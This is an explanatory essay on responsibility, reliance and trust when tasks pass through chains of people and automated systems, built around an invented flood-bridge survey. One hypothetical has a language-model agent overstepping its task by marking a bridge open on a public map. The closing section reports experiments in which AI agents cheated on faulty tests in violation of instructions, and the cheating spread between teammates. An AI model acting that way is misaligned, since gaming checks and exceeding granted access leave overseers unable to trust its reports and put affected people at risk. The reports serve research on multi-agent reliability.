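# Responsibility and reliance when tasks are delegated through chains of automated systems

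## The people and machines in a delegated task

Delegation means giving another party a task that serves one's own goal, usually with some authority to carry it out. People have long delegated work to other people, and now also delegate it to automated systems. Those systems may pass parts of the work to other systems, so a single task can run through a chain of people and machines. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers study these chains because an error at one point can cause harm at another, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible.

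Either party to a delegation can be a machine. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe people who delegate to AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little guidance), agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that delegate to people, much as ride-hailing software already assigns trips to drivers. They stress that the delegating party assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI agent's parts may have several different designers, owners and operators, none of whom directly determines how the whole agent behaves.

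### The bridge survey

This invented case includes most of the parties that matter. A flood has cut off a valley. A relief agency wants to send trucks of drinking water across a bridge and asks a nearby army unit whether the bridge is passable. The unit's commander orders a survey from a private drone firm. The firm launches a drone, and a route planner (a program that computes the flight path) directs it over the bridge and back. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, marks the bridge "intact". A language-model agent, built on the same kind of model as a chatbot, reports in a short summary that the bridge is open to traffic. The firm sends the summary to the commander, who forwards it to the agency. But the flood has damaged the bridge. The deck gives way under the first truck, the driver escapes with injuries, and the river sweeps away the truck and its load.

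Most parts of a chain of automated systems already exist. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an Army engineer drone team photographed a badly damaged bridge near Newland, North Carolina, according to the U.S. Army's *With bird’s-eye view, Army engineer researchers, Soldiers respond to Hurricane Helene*. Wentling (2024), in *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief*, reported that an Army AI system helped responders in the same relief effort decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed. *Wie eine Mini-Drohne Risse im Beton aufspürt* (Römer, 2026) describes an autonomous drone that could make bridge inspectors' work easier and find cracks that nobody sees. Armies are also combining such systems. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* describes an August 2026 exercise in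 which autonomous trucks, drone swarms and mine-detection systems worked on a single problem.

| Party in the example | Role | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Relief agency | Client | Wants the result and depends on it |
| Army unit | Principal | Lends its authority to the task |
| Officer in charge of the unit | Commander | Directs the people and systems that carry out the task |
| Drone firm | Contractor and operator | Takes on the survey, and runs the automated systems while they work |
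| Makers of the drone and the software | Suppliers | Build or provide the parts |
| Route planner, classifier, language-model agent | Automated systems | Each performs one piece of the task |
| Driver, people waiting for water | Affected persons | Bear the harm if the result is wrong |

The client and the principal are often the same party. A homeowner who hires a surveyor wants the survey and can also call it off. The relief agency is in a weaker position, because it cannot give the commander orders, choose the drone firm or inspect the software. If it had hired the firm itself, it would have been both client and principal. A party can also have more than one role in the chain. The drone firm is the army's contractor, but it also delegates work to the classifier, which is then the firm's contractor. Each handover from the party that delegates to the party that performs is a link.

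"Automated system" is a broad term. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reserves "automated" for systems that perform specific tasks within limits that humans set, and "autonomous" for systems that use AI to determine their own course of action, including in situations nobody programmed them for. It also notes that experts disagree about where many systems belong. A route planner that follows a fixed grid is closer to automated and a language-model agent is closer to autonomous, though a single survey may need both.

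The loss of the truck raises two questions that recur in every chain of this kind: who depends on whom, and who answers for an error? The agency relies on the commander, meaning it acts on the assumption that the commander's part is correct. The commander relies on the firm, and the firm relies on the classifier. So the agency's truck depends on a program the agency may never have heard of, and the driver depends on all four. The second question is harder to state precisely because "answering for" an error can mean at least five things.

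### Five senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain, quoted in Johnson's *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but a court found him criminally responsible for negligence, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. "Responsible" means something different nearly every time. Tognazzini's *Responsibility* (2013) summarises the main senses as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault". Accountability, the duty to explain oneself to someone, is a fifth. Other lists differ a little. The Edinburgh Declaration on responsible AI, adopted in Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), also has five senses, but one of them is how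 trustworthy a person or organisation is.

Some further details make the senses easier to distinguish in the bridge case. Suppose the damage was faint, but the supplier had advertised the classifier as able to detect damage that faint. The supplier had known for months that muddy floodwater causes wrong labels, and had kept quiet to protect sales. The drone firm's contract required a member of staff to look through the photographs before any report went out. Someone did so with ordinary care but missed the damage. The army had promised the agency in writing that it would pay for any vehicle lost on a route it reported open.

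Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest using what lawyers call the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The weakened deck, the weight of the truck, the false label, and the fact that everyone who received the label or the summary acted on it were together enough to put the truck in the river. Without the label, the remaining conditions would not have been enough, so the label was a cause. By the same reasoning, so were the flood and the agency's choice to send the truck. The test gives a yes or no for each condition and does not rank causes.

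The classifier is therefore causally responsible, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be responsible in most of the other senses. In their view, an AI system can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot have moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Burgess is more open to change and imagines a future in which the law treats an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual.

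Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Having a duty does not imply having failed in it. In the example, the drone firm had the duty to check the photographs and fulfilled it. Porter and colleagues add that a role can itself be unreasonable. They ask whether its description is clear, whether it suits the context, whether the person can carry it out and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. A reviewer with two seconds for each photograph could not carry out the role, and it would be unfair to blame that person for missing a crack.

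Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and it requires more than causing something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may well not deserve blame for it. Porter and colleagues set three conditions for moral responsibility: the person was a cause of the outcome, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care others can expect.

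The supplier meets all of these conditions, since it knew of the defect, could have warned its customers and owed them a warning. The commander had no reason to suspect the summary, and so does not meet them all. Devitt holds that uninformed people escape blame unless they prevented themselves from being informed, so a commander who had thrown away the supplier's warning unread would not have this excuse. Being unable to act is also an excuse. Porter and colleagues imagine a collision at sea in which a remote operator cannot steer a crewless ship away because the data connection has dropped. They do not hold the operator morally responsible for failing to steer, but they ask whether the operator could have raised an alarm to the other vessel. Some philosophers worry that in certain accidents nobody will meet the conditions for blame, which would leave a "responsibility gap".

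Accountability is a relationship, and it takes two parties. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as holding between an actor and a "forum": the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The commander owes such an account to headquarters, even if the commander turns out to be blameless. Headquarters stands above the commander, but a forum need not be the actor's principal. Courts and professional associations judge people who never worked for them. Publishing the drone footage would not be enough, because Bovens requires that some particular forum scrutinise the conduct. The agency may find that it has no accountability relationship at all. It can ask the commander what happened, but unless the commander has to answer and stands to lose something by answering badly,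 the agency receives only information. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something else, namely deserving blame.)

Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay for harm. In the example, the army is liable because it made a written promise, even though it broke no rule of care. Without the promise, a common-law court would probably consider whether the army was negligent. Porter and colleagues list four elements of negligence: a duty of care to the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of a kind that the duty covered. Criminal liability usually also requires a guilty state of mind. Command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, would not apply because no subordinate committed a crime.

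So the classifier contributed to the loss, the drone firm had the duty to check, the supplier deserves the blame, the commander has to explain the loss, and the army pays for it. If the details were different, these roles would fall to different parties, and one party can have several of them.

Writers disagree somewhat about how closely the senses of responsibility are connected. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both moral responsibility and liability, though sufficient for neither. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that vicarious responsibility is an exception because it can attach to a party that contributed nothing, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Johnson similarly describes strict liability as liability without wrongdoing or any causal connection, and gives the example of a company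 that took every precaution and still sold a defective product. The example shows liability without wrongdoing, but not without a causal connection, because the company made the product. An insurer is a clearer example of a party that pays for a loss it did not help cause. In either case, knowing who pays does not establish who caused the harm, let alone who deserves blame for it.

### Three kinds of error

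So far, the classifier has been the part that failed. The truck could also have ended up in the river in two other ways, each needing a different remedy.

A faulty component does its own job badly, like a classifier that marks a bridge intact when the photographs show damage. Devitt notes that a person may need to verify such a program's labels or trust them, and that an undetected mistake adds to that person's burden. Better training data or a better classifier would remove the error.

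In a faulty handover, each part works but something is lost between them. The classifier might report "deck intact, supports not visible", for example, and the summary might keep only the first two words. Or the agency might ask about loaded trucks, while the commander's order to the firm mentions only whether the bridge is standing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches of intent can spread quickly down a long chain when each agent passes on a request without questioning it. Johnson similarly observes that errors can enter engineering projects when people put separately made parts together. Handovers can also leave duties unclear. *What's my role?* lists three ways this happens: nobody has the duty, two parties have it, or nobody has told the party who has it. If the firm assumes that an army engineer will check the photographs and the army assumes that the firm has already done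 so, improving the classifier will not help.

A decision to delegate is faulty when it gives a task to a party that could not have done it properly. If the flood had washed out the riverbed beneath the bridge's supports, photographs of the deck would not have shown the damage, however accurate the classifier and the summary were. The mistake would have been using photographs to judge whether the bridge could bear a load. Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching the task to the contractor's capabilities and using stricter safeguards where the effects are irreversible. Sending a loaded truck onto a bridge calls for such safeguards because a collapse cannot be undone.

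Imagining repairs is a rough way to tell the three apart. If a flawless version of one part would have saved the truck, that part was faulty. If flawless parts would not have helped but a complete message would, the handover was at fault. If neither would have helped, whoever delegated the task should have kept it or given it to another party. Burgess similarly sorts a car's failures into a component that does not work, a designer who overlooked a situation and a driver who exceeded the limits. However, a car with one driver involves far fewer handovers than a chain.

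Real accidents will often involve more than one kind of problem. In the collision that Porter and colleagues describe, the manufacturer has judged the ship's own system safe enough to take over. The connection to the shore then fails, so the operator's command never reaches the ship, and the ship's system cannot classify the other vessel because salt covers the cameras. Repairing the cameras would leave the other two problems in place.

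## What delegation hands over

To say that a handover failed, we have to know what it was meant to hand over. That may be a result to achieve, a method to follow, decisions to make along the way, the job of checking the work, or several of these. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council set out a theory that distinguishes them. Engineers in Sweden later built a version of the theory into drones.

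### Weak, mild and strict delegation

Suppose the army inspects the valley's bridges every morning for its own convoys. The relief agency hears of this and plans its deliveries around the inspections without telling anyone. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, call this weak delegation. The agency wants the bridges inspected, believes the army can and will inspect them in time, prefers to leave it to the army, and therefore sends no engineer of its own. Weak delegation is closer to reliance than to delegation in the everyday sense, because the agency never assigns the army a task and the army breaks no promise to the agency if it skips a morning.

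Strict delegation, which later writers also call strong delegation, rests on an agreement. The agency asks for an inspection and the commander accepts. Each now knows what the other wants and expects, and the commander has a commitment to the agency that skipping the inspection would break.

In mild delegation, one party gets another to act without any agreement. The agency might announce that its trucks will cross at noon, hoping that the army will feel obliged to inspect the bridge first. The slides of a talk called *Delegation and mental states* list this form between weak and strict delegation. In a paper of the same name, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) make a similar distinction between passive delegation, which exploits what someone will do anyway, and active delegation, which induces them to act. The active delegator believes that the other party will not act unless induced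 to. They prove, within their logic of belief and choice, that an active delegator intends the other party to act and a passive one does not. This difference bears on blame, because an agency that had manoeuvred the army into a hasty inspection could hardly say that it had merely made use of an inspection the army was going to carry out anyway.

### Open and closed tasks

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as an action paired with the result it should bring about. A closed task specifies the action, such as "fly this path at twenty metres and take a picture every two seconds". An open task may specify only the result, such as "find out whether the bridge will bear a loaded truck", and the contractor has to work out how. Most tasks fall in between. A task can also leave open whether to act at all. If the task is "inspect the supports if they need it", the contractor has to decide what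 counts as needing it.

Delegators often have to leave a task open because they lack local and current knowledge. A commander, for example, cannot know which way the wind will blow over a river at eleven o'clock. Even a closed task leaves the contractor a little discretion, since the contractor must at least monitor and adjust the work while doing it.

Checking the result is a separate action, and Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for it: the delegator can keep it, give it to the contractor, give it to a third party, or give it up. The commander could look through the photographs, have the drone firm do so, send them to an army engineer, or forward the summary unchecked. Often nobody states the choice, and people infer it from their roles or from what happened last time. Giving the check to several parties adds another ambiguity. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*,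 distinguish orders that every member of a group must carry out ("all of you stand up") from orders that one member can carry out for all ("someone shut the door"). "Check the photographs", sent to both the firm and the engineers, could be either kind of order.

A contractor's autonomy grows as the task becomes more open, the delegator does less of the checking, and the contractor makes more of the decisions. When people delegate only parts of a plan and leave those parts open, there may be nobody who knows the whole plan, even though someone knows each part. Falcone and Castelfranchi count this as a strength because it lets a group do what no member could have planned. But it can also lead to a bridge collapsing under a truck, if the agency knows the truck's weight, the firm knows that it photographed only the deck, and no one knows both.

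### Doing less, more or something else

A contractor can fully understand a task, mean well, and still do something other than what the delegator asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi sort these mismatches by what the contractor changes. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), an experiment based on their theory, gives a fuller list. Suppose the commander has told the drone firm to photograph the bridge deck from above and report by noon whether it is intact.

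| Kind of help | What the contractor does | In the bridge survey |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the delegator asked | The firm photographs the whole deck from above and reports on it |
| Sub-help | Only part of the task | The firm photographs the near half before the battery runs low |
| Over-help | The whole task and something extra | The firm also photographs the approach roads |
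| Critical help | Reaches the result by a different plan | In low cloud, the firm films the deck from a hillside with a long lens |
| Hyper-critical help | Drops the task to serve another interest of the delegator | The firm sees people stranded on a roof and uses the drone to guide a boat to them |

Incomplete work does little harm if the contractor admits to it. If a report reads "near half intact, far half not photographed", the commander can send another drone. A summary that reads only "intact" is dangerous because it hides the fact that the far half was not photographed.

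The other departures are attempts to help more, and Falcone and Castelfranchi expect delegators to welcome most of them. They also describe how such help can cause trouble. The change may interfere with parts of the plan that the contractor cannot see, as when the drone photographing the approach roads strays into a rescue helicopter's path. The delegator may know that the new method will not give the right result, because a camera on a hillside cannot show holes in the road. Or the contractor may not be entitled to make the decision, even if it is a good one.

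*Redefining User Expectations* tested how people react to a machine that can depart from their request. At an exhibition centre in Rome, 84 visitors each received two virtual art tours from a small humanoid robot. For one tour, the robot gave literal help by choosing works from the period the visitor had asked for. For the other, it gave critical help: it also considered the importance of the works and how crowded their rooms would be, and it could choose works from outside that period. On average, critical help made visitors more satisfied with the tour but less satisfied with the robot's choice.

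The evidence is weaker than it looks. Visitors rated the robot's choice against the tastes they had stated, so a tour that departed from those tastes was likely to score lower. Satisfaction with the tour also rose only among visitors who had critical help first. Still, people may plausibly like the results of initiative but be uneasy about the initiative itself, and a commander with a convoy waiting has more reason for unease than a museum visitor.

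### Drones that delegate to each other

*A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, by Doherty, Heintz and Landén, describes working software from Linköping University that implements strict delegation. Human operators can delegate to unmanned aircraft, and the aircraft can delegate to each other or back to the operators. The system models delegation as a speech act, an utterance that itself does something, as a promise creates an obligation.

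What one party delegates is a task with three parts: a plan, a goal, and constraints such as deadlines and fuel. In the paper's notation this is τ = (α, φ, cons). Suppose a large drone, A, has to establish by noon whether the bridge's supports are sound, but cannot fly low enough to see them. A smaller drone, B, can. For A to delegate the task to B, four preconditions must hold:

1. A has the goal φ.
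2. A believes that B can carry out the task.
3. A believes that it depends on B for the task.
4. B believes that it can carry out the task.

For an aircraft, "believing that it can" amounts to its software finding a workable plan. If the speech act succeeds, six postconditions hold:

1. B also has the goal φ, and is aware of it.
2. B is committed to the plan.
3. B believes that A has the goal.
4. B can carry out the task, and intends to.
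5. A intends B to carry out the plan.
6. A and B mutually believe all of the above, and B has a commitment to A to achieve the task for A.

This version describes a closed task, in which B follows A's plan. In an open task, B may substitute its own plan and constraints, but A has to agree that they are viable. A and B therefore agree on any critical help in advance.

Real missions have many parts, so the system represents each one as a task specification tree, a data structure that links goals to plans and plans to smaller tasks. The tree for the bridge might have "report on the bridge by noon" at the top, with branches for photographing the deck, filming the supports and sending the images. Different aircraft can take different branches, and a branch can divide again.

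An aircraft first checks whether it can achieve a goal alone. It consults a specification of its capabilities, then runs a planner or searches a store of known actions. If it finds no way, it looks for a contractor through an auction. The hard part is establishing that a candidate can do its share given what the others are doing. Doherty and colleagues treat this as a distributed constraint satisfaction problem. Each aircraft has unknowns, such as when it takes off and how much fuel it uses, and the software searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If aircraft B has battery for twelve minutes but needs nine to film the supports and four to get home, no values will work and B cannot accept the task.

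Delegation in this system is recursive. If B needs a third aircraft to relay its video, B delegates the relay just as A delegated the filming, and the relay's constraints are added to the problem. An aircraft high in the chain therefore does not accept a task without assurance that others can help. A delegator can also forbid its contractor to delegate further.

The group tested a prototype in simulation and on real unmanned aircraft, and worked through an emergency mission with several of them as a case study. But no software can guarantee the step from believing that B can do the task to B being able to do it. Before the speech act, A and B only have that belief, but afterwards the specification defines B as able. The constraint check narrows the gap between belief and ability, but it relies on capability specifications that somebody had to write. If B's specification lists "assess bridge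 supports" but its camera cannot see below the waterline, the check will pass and the assessment will be worthless.

The preconditions also cover ability and need, but not whether A has the authority to give B the task. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, treat authority as central and describe two kinds of delegation. In the first, the delegator permits something previously forbidden, and the other party can refuse, as when a car owner has a mechanic repair the car. In the second, the delegator imposes a duty, as when a company's president sends an employee to a press meeting. Someone who lacks the power to give the permission or impose the duty has not delegated anything. A drone could meet all four Linköping preconditions while handing over a flight that nobody had cleared.

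### Long chains of AI agents

The Linköping aircraft negotiate within a fixed protocol, but AI agents built on language models can pass almost any request to almost any other agent. Tomašev and colleagues ask how to keep the resulting chains of delegation under control, and they take much of their answer from research on human organisations.

A subordinate's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions it carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI model, they argue, safety training and the system's standing instructions set the zone, and the model complies with anything that does not trigger a firm prohibition. "Summarise this survey in one sentence" triggers none, but the request is risky if a bridge survey reads "deck intact, supports not visible" and the summary will decide whether a loaded truck sets off. They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which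 an agent recognises when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenges the delegator or asks a human to verify the request. In this case the agent would ask what the summary was for.

A steep *authority gradient* is a large difference in rank, experience or ability that stops people from communicating. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have also used it to study errors in medicine. Senior people overestimate what juniors know and give them vague instructions, while juniors keep their doubts to themselves. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same from AI agents. A capable agent may overestimate the one it delegates to, and a model that tends to please may accept a task it should question.

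Their advice on irreversible tasks is hard to reconcile with this. They recommend steeper authority gradients for actions that nobody can undo, presumably so that the delegator keeps tighter control. But by their own account, a steep gradient keeps a subordinate from objecting, and objections matter most when the action is irreversible. Letting an agent object freely but not act alone would avoid the conflict, although permission to act and freedom to object would then have to be set separately, and they describe only one gradient.

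In a long chain, the person whose intention started the work may be many links away from whoever finally acts. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum", in which no party in the chain answers for the outcome. They propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either assume all liability for what happens downstream or stop and ask for renewed authority. In the bridge survey, the natural place for a firebreak is just before the report goes to the relief agency. The drone firm would either accept liability for any truck that crossed in reliance on the report, or return to the commander and explain what the photographs could not show.

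The first of these options is hard to take literally when the contractor is a program. An AI agent cannot bear legal duties or pay damages, so some company or person behind it has to assume the liability. Unless such a party has agreed to this beforehand, the agent can only stop. But a chain that pauses at every link loses the speed that made delegation attractive, and a commander who receives forty requests for renewed authority in a morning may start approving them unread. Firebreaks should therefore presumably be few and placed before irreversible steps.

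Tomašev and colleagues propose cognitive friction and liability firebreaks as part of a framework for people who design agent protocols. They do not test whether agents can tell an ambiguous request from a harmless one, or whether firebreaks prevent losses. Evidence from cockpits and hospitals supports the authority gradient, but applying it to chains of agents relies on analogy.

### Whether responsibility can be delegated

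Managers and military officers often say that one can delegate authority but not responsibility. If that is right, a firebreak cannot relieve the people above it of anything, and can only add someone below who is also responsible. The saying is short enough to hide its argument, which might run like this:

1. The principal owes somebody a result, or at least owes them care in producing it.
2. Only the person to whom the principal owes this can release the principal from it.
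3. Delegation is an arrangement between the principal and the contractor, so it does not release the principal.
4. What the contractor does with the principal's authority counts as the principal's own act.
5. Therefore the principal remains responsible both for the result and for what the contractor does to reach it.

The argument joins two ideas that can come apart. One is about promised results and the other is about acts.

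The idea about results is hard to deny. The commander told the agency that the army would find out whether the bridge was passable, and hiring a drone firm does not remove that duty. The agency could release the commander, for example by agreeing to deal with the firm directly, but the commander and the firm cannot arrange this between themselves. The firm does take on a duty of its own, to the commander. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, notes that delegation within an organisation usually passes on "some responsibility or duty", along with resources. Responsibility in the sense of duty therefore grows along a chain, because each delegation adds a duty without removing the delegator's own.

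The idea about acts is an old legal principle, *qui facit per alium facit per se*: whoever acts through another acts in person. Norman and Reed make it an axiom of their logic. If S(x, A) means that x is responsible for bringing about A, the axiom is

S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A).

In words, if x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, then x is responsible for A. Y is responsible as well, by the companion theorem S(x, S(y, A)) → S(y, A). The axiom does not suit every theory of action. Some logicians assume that each agent's choices are independent of everyone else's, which would mean that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. This objection is strongest when the contractor is a person with a will of their own, and weak when it is a route planner.

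Norman and Reed's logic supports the saying less than it seems to. S(x, A) implies that A has happened, and they stress that the logic describes what agents bring about, not what they ought to do. So the axiom can make the commander responsible for a truck being on a broken bridge, but it cannot show that the commander owed anyone a sound report or deserves blame for the collapse.

A contractor who exceeds the task is a harder case for the idea about acts. Suppose the firm's language-model agent, assigned only to write a summary for the commander, also marks the bridge as open on a public road map. A farmer sees the map, drives onto the bridge and is hurt. The commander made no promise to the farmer and did not authorise the change to the map, so neither half of the argument applies to the commander. The firm did not authorise the change either, but it deployed the agent with access to the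 map.

Norman and Reed discuss a case with the same structure, in which a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and kills his family. They ask whether the consultant is responsible for the deaths themselves or only for having made them possible. They find the first conclusion too strong for most social and legal systems. The second leaves room for a charge of negligence, which depends on what the consultant knew about the danger. By the same reasoning, the firm is responsible for having made the post possible, and its blame depends on whether it should have expected an agent with that access to use it. The saying that responsibility cannot be delegated does not help answer that question, because what matters is the firm's own decision to give the access.

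Now suppose that the firm's contract forbids subcontracting, but the firm is short of staff and hires a freelance pilot anyway. The pilot wrongly reports that the bridge is sound, and on the way home flies the drone through the roof of a greenhouse. On Longin and Nguyen's account, the firm had no power to permit the flight, so it did not delegate the survey, even though the flight took place and the commander acted on the report.

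For the false report, the saying holds at every link. The firm still owed the commander a careful survey after handing the work to someone else, and handing it over broke a second duty. The commander still owes the agency an answer about the bridge and an explanation of why the first one was wrong. For the greenhouse, responsibility stops below the commander. The pilot was not using any authority that came from the commander, so the damage is not the commander's act, though the law on subcontractors may settle who pays on other grounds. The commander's order does not excuse the firm either, since it did not cover what the firm did. A pilot who sincerely believed that the firm was free to subcontract has an excuse for taking the job, but not for damaging the greenhouse.

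## Relying on a chain of systems

Relying on another party or system requires only acting on the assumption that it will do, or has done, its part correctly. A commander who acts on a freelance pilot's report relies on that pilot, even if the drone firm that hired the pilot had no right to do so and the commander does not know the pilot exists. Reliance can therefore extend much further down a chain than valid delegation can.

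### Reliance and trust

People rely on ropes, clocks and bridges as well as on each other. Most philosophers who write about trust think it is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it involves. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could treat him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, which is why a failure can amount to betrayal. Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) focuses instead on the attitude of the person who trusts, who is ready to feel betrayed by a failure and grateful for a success. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that trusting people to do something means believing they have a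 commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

These accounts can disagree about the relief agency that plans its deliveries around the army's morning inspections without telling anyone. Hawley's test implies that the agency relies on the army but does not trust it, because the agency knows the army has promised it nothing. Holton's implies that the agency may be trusting the army if the agency's staff would feel betrayed by a missed inspection. Hawley's test seems better here, because the staff might well feel betrayed but would have no grounds for complaint.

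Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, use "trust" more broadly, to mean the mental counterpart of delegation. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, divides their model into a belief about the other party, a decision to rely on it, and the act of entrusting it with the task. Although the belief comes in degrees, the decision is yes or no, such as whether to send a truck.

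Castelfranchi and Falcone measure the belief by multiplying the delegator's confidence in three things: that conditions will allow the task, that the contractor can do it, and that the contractor will do it. Suppose the commander is 95% sure that the weather will let a drone fly, 90% sure that the firm can judge a bridge, and 98% sure that the firm will do the job. The degree of trust is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The decision to rely on the firm also depends on how much risk the commander accepts, and some losses may be too great to risk at any probability.

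Their main point is that the 0.84 is not enough by itself. An excellent firm in fog and a mediocre one in sunshine might both score 0.84, but the commander should wait for better weather in the first case and hire another firm in the second. The formula also assumes that the three numbers are independent, but they often are not, because fog can both ground a drone and make a competent firm worse at reading its photographs.

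Whether anyone can trust a machine depends largely on which account of trust is right. A classifier has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on Baier's and Hawley's accounts people can only rely on it. Durante describes two positions. On the first, trust requires a human relationship, and people want predictability from software. On the second, trust is a way of acting under uncertainty, which interactions with autonomous programs also involve, and the trusted party need not be human. Durante favours extending trust to such programs.

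Language-model agents make the question harder, because an agent can write "I will check every photograph", which has the form of a commitment. If it skips half of them, there is nobody in the program to resent, and an apology from it would not repair anything. Unlike a classifier, people also sometimes take more care because they know that someone is counting on them. "Reliance" is therefore the safer word for what people do with machines, although a commander can still trust the people who built them.

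Someone who cannot trust a party can still make reliance on it safer. In Durante's example, a contract compensates a concert producer if the band fails to appear, and a recording lets the show go ahead if the band is unfit to play. A good live performance still depends on the musicians' ability and will. In the bridge survey, the army's promise to pay compensates for lost vehicles, while a barrier that stays down until an engineer has looked at the supports could prevent such losses.

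### Relying on a system one has never seen

The truck's safety depends on the drone firm's image classifier even if the commander has never heard of the classifier. Does the commander also rely on it?

Reliance requires an assumption. A commander who has never heard of the particular classifier cannot assume anything about it specifically, but can assume that whatever the firm uses to judge the photographs works well enough. That general assumption is enough for second-hand reliance, and most people who use complicated services make it all the time.

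Second-hand reliance can stop partway down a chain. If someone at the firm examines each photograph without seeing the label and reports only what they saw, the commander relies on that person, and a false label does no harm. Reliance on the firm also stops if it passes on the label but warns that nobody has verified it. A commander who sends the truck anyway accepts the risk that the classifier is wrong, and can't claim to have assumed that the firm had checked. A different problem arises when the commander uses the report for another purpose. If the firm vouches only for the deck, a commander who uses its report to decide whether the supports will hold is relying on a judgement that nobody made.

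Trust passes along a chain even less reliably. A patient may trust a doctor who trusts a stockbroker, but that gives the patient no reason to ask the stockbroker for medical advice. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, this is because trust concerns a particular party and a particular task. The firm may be excellent at flying drones and poor at choosing classifiers. The commander needs it to do both well, but has probably only seen it fly drones.

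Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest collecting evidence about a contractor until the next piece would cost more than it is worth. That is sensible advice for one delegator. In a chain, however, each party may stop early because it assumes that another has looked, as when the firm and the supplier each leave it to the other to test the classifier on flood photographs. (Whether the supplier or the firm should answer for this is a further question.)

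### Adding up the errors

Suppose that the survey has five links, that each is right 98% of the time, and that an error at any link makes the final report wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five links are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so nearly one report in ten is wrong.

A person who checks the final report can catch some of these errors. If the check catches 70% of them and never spoils a correct report, about 2.9% of reports are still wrong. If it catches only 30%, about 6.7% are wrong. To get back to 2.9% with the weaker check, the firm would have to reduce each link's error rate from 2% to about 0.8%.

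The 90.4% figure rests on the strong assumption that the links fail independently. If all five failed on exactly the same surveys, the chain would be right 98% of the time, so shared weaknesses can make a chain more reliable than the multiplication suggests. But they are harmful when one link is supposed to check another. Suppose the firm runs a second classifier and reports a bridge as intact only if both agree. If each misses damage 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 0.04% of the time. If the suppliers trained both on the same photographs, none of which showed muddy floodwater, the two may fail together, and both could miss damage as much as 2% of the time, which is fifty times as often.

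An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in particular conditions. Suppose 4% of surveys take place during floods. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time in ordinary conditions and 26% of the time in floods has an overall error rate of 2%. The supplier can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but a relief agency that asks about bridges only during floods will get a wrong label about one time in four.

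### Errors that spread between agents

In the cases so far, each link made its own errors, even when several errors had a shared cause. AI agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's errors. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which a shared library automatically stored accepted proofs, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

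*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, labelled as accepted or rejected.

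Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the opening experiment. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Agents in a team therefore can't be assumed to cheat independently. If two agents each cheated 4% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.16% of cases. If the second agent instead cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat in about 3.8% of cases, more than twenty times as often.

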